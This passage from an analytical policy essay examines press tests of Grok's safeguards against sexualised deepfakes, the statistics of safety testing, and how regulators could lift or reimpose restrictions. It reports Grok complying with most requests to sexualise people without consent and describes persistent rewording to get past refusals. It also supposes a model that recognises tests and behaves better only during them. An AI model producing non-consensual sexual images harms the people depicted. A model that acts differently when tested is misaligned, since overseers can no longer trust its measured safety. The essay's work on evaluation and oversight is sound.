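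Reuters then ran the most systematic of the press tests. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other clothed and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests.

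The share fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Some of the apparent refusals may also have been malfunctions. Of the 24 requests that produced no such picture, Grok said only seven were inappropriate. In other cases it gave no answer, showed an error or pictured someone else. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused identical or nearly identical requests, so better safeguards were clearly possible.

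The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which American laws on intimate images might cover. Their results therefore don't show how Grok would have handled the most serious requests.

In June, the magazine WIRED looked for existing pictures instead of requesting new ones. It found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician publicly visible on grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). xAI removed the links WIRED had found after the magazine asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). This kind of search can show that the company leaves such pictures online, but not how often Grok refuses to make them.

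In a Guardian test published on 1 October, the reporter Johana Bhuiyan used a picture of an AI-generated woman, so no real person was at risk. Grok refused to remove the woman's dress. It then offered a "less explicit version" in which the dress might become underwear, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). A tester who recorded only the first answer would have counted it as a pass. Grok and ChatGPT also removed the woman's hijab when asked, and whether that is a failure depends on how an order defines undressing.

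These tests are good evidence that Grok's safeguards were still weak in late January. They can't show how much the safeguards improved by autumn, because the journalists asked for different things and scored the answers differently. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, used a better design when it tested six image generators on fake election images in the spring and repeated the same tests in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real safety improvements at only one company.

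### How much a clean test proves

A small test can prove that a feature is broken, but it takes a much larger one to show that failures are rare. Suppose testers send 3,000 requests that are representative of what people ask for, and none produces a forbidden picture. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. Setting that chance at 5% gives:

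(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

If the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, testing would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. When no test fails, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

Grok posted about 4.6 million images in the 11 days that CCDH studied. The table applies the upper bound to that number.

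| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Forbidden images that this would allow among 4.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 46,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4,600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 460 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 46 |

A representative sample may contain few of the requests that matter. If one request in a hundred is an attempt to undress somebody, 3,000 tests include only about 30 such attempts. Even if the feature passes all 30, its failure rate on those attempts could still be almost 10%. Testers therefore learn more by concentrating on forbidden requests, and they can use the logs to estimate how common those requests are.

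Determined misusers push the real rate above the measured one because they keep trying after a refusal. If each new wording has a 0.1% chance of working, someone who tries 500 wordings has about a 39% chance of success. Successful users can tell others, and Clubic reports that guides to getting round Grok's limits circulate publicly. If 10,000 people each made one request with a shared wording that worked half the time, they would get about 5,000 forbidden pictures, more than the test seemed to allow for the whole 11 days.

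The calculation also assumes that the model treats a test like any other request. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during those tests. An AI model might similarly recognise tests from clues such as unnatural wording or a familiar stock photograph, even if nobody designed it to. If it recognised 90% of the 3,000 tests and refused those automatically, only the other 300 would be informative. The upper bound would rise to 1%, or 46,000 images, and the testers would have no way of knowing.

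Testers can reduce this risk by using established accounts and copying the way real users write. They should also compare their results with a random sample from the logs. If similar requests fail more often in the logs than in the tests, the model may be responding differently to testers.

### Conditions for lifting a restriction

Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X confirmed that the required safeguards were in place. Reuters began its second round of tests four days later, and Grok complied with two thirds of the requests. X's confirmation was a weak basis for lifting the block, even though X may have applied stricter limits in Malaysia than in the countries where the reporters worked.

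An authority should set the standard for lifting a restriction when it imposes one. For a feature that can undress real people in pictures, it might require 95% confidence that no more than 0.01% of forbidden requests succeed, with tests covering men and women and every route to the feature. A company could meet this standard with 30,000 tests and no failures. If one test failed, it would need about 47,000 in total. The standard should stay the same in each round of testing, but the prompts should be new and secret.

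The company should not be able to keep taking the test until it passes. A feature whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so its chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts is better than even. After a failure, the company should have to show what it changed before it tries again.

The standard also has to measure the harm itself, because a company can review reports quickly and still make the wrong decisions. In October X reported meeting the targets it had agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of hate and terrorist content more quickly. Ofcom was still concerned about how well X removed the content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

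Once the feature passes, it can return in stages, as Anthropic's models did when approved organisations regained Mythos 5 before the public regained Fable 5. An image editor might first return to a random 1% of users. At January's volume, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about four forbidden pictures a day instead of more than 400. Some of those users would try things the testers had not thought of. Others might find a way around the safeguards but not use it until the full release, so checks should continue even if the first stage reveals few problems.

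A monitoring period should follow. For an image editor, weekly figures would be better at first than quarterly ones like those X sends Ofcom, because a surge like January's could be over before the first quarterly report. The authority should also repeat its own tests without warning and after every major change to the model.

If the feature relapses, the restriction should return automatically, without a new case. Otherwise a company could strengthen its filter for the test and relax it afterwards. The Amsterdam order's conditional ban on X works similarly, but the order does not make anyone responsible for testing for a relapse.

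Before reimposing restrictions, the authority should reproduce the failure and confirm that there is a repeatable method of causing it or that the failure rate is above the limit. One picture is not enough, because people can fake screenshots and a standard that allows a 0.01% failure rate will let a few forbidden pictures through. A repeatable way of making sexual images of children should bring back full suspension. For a lesser failure, the feature could return to the previous stage.

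### When a restriction never ends

An AI feature could stay restricted for years longer than anyone intended, as Wells Fargo did under its asset cap. An official who lifts a restriction too early may be blamed for the next victim, but few people will notice the harmless image edits that a restriction blocks. The safest course for the official is therefore to ask for more evidence.

A standard of zero failures would make this worse, because probably no filter could meet it. A vague standard can have the same effect. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that in June, Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence that xAI's new restrictions were effective. Expecting the company to supply that evidence is fair, provided the regulator explains what would be enough.

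To prevent an endless restriction, a deadline for the authority would be better than a fixed end date, which the company could wait out. Once the company submitted its results, the authority might have 30 days to run its own test and publish its decision, which the company could appeal. If the authority missed the deadline, the feature could return to 1% of users under monitoring. That would carry some risk, so the rule should not apply where the failure involved sexual images of children.

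Some features may never pass because no available filter works well enough. In that case, the authority should have to seek a permanent ban through a full hearing instead of repeatedly renewing a temporary restriction.
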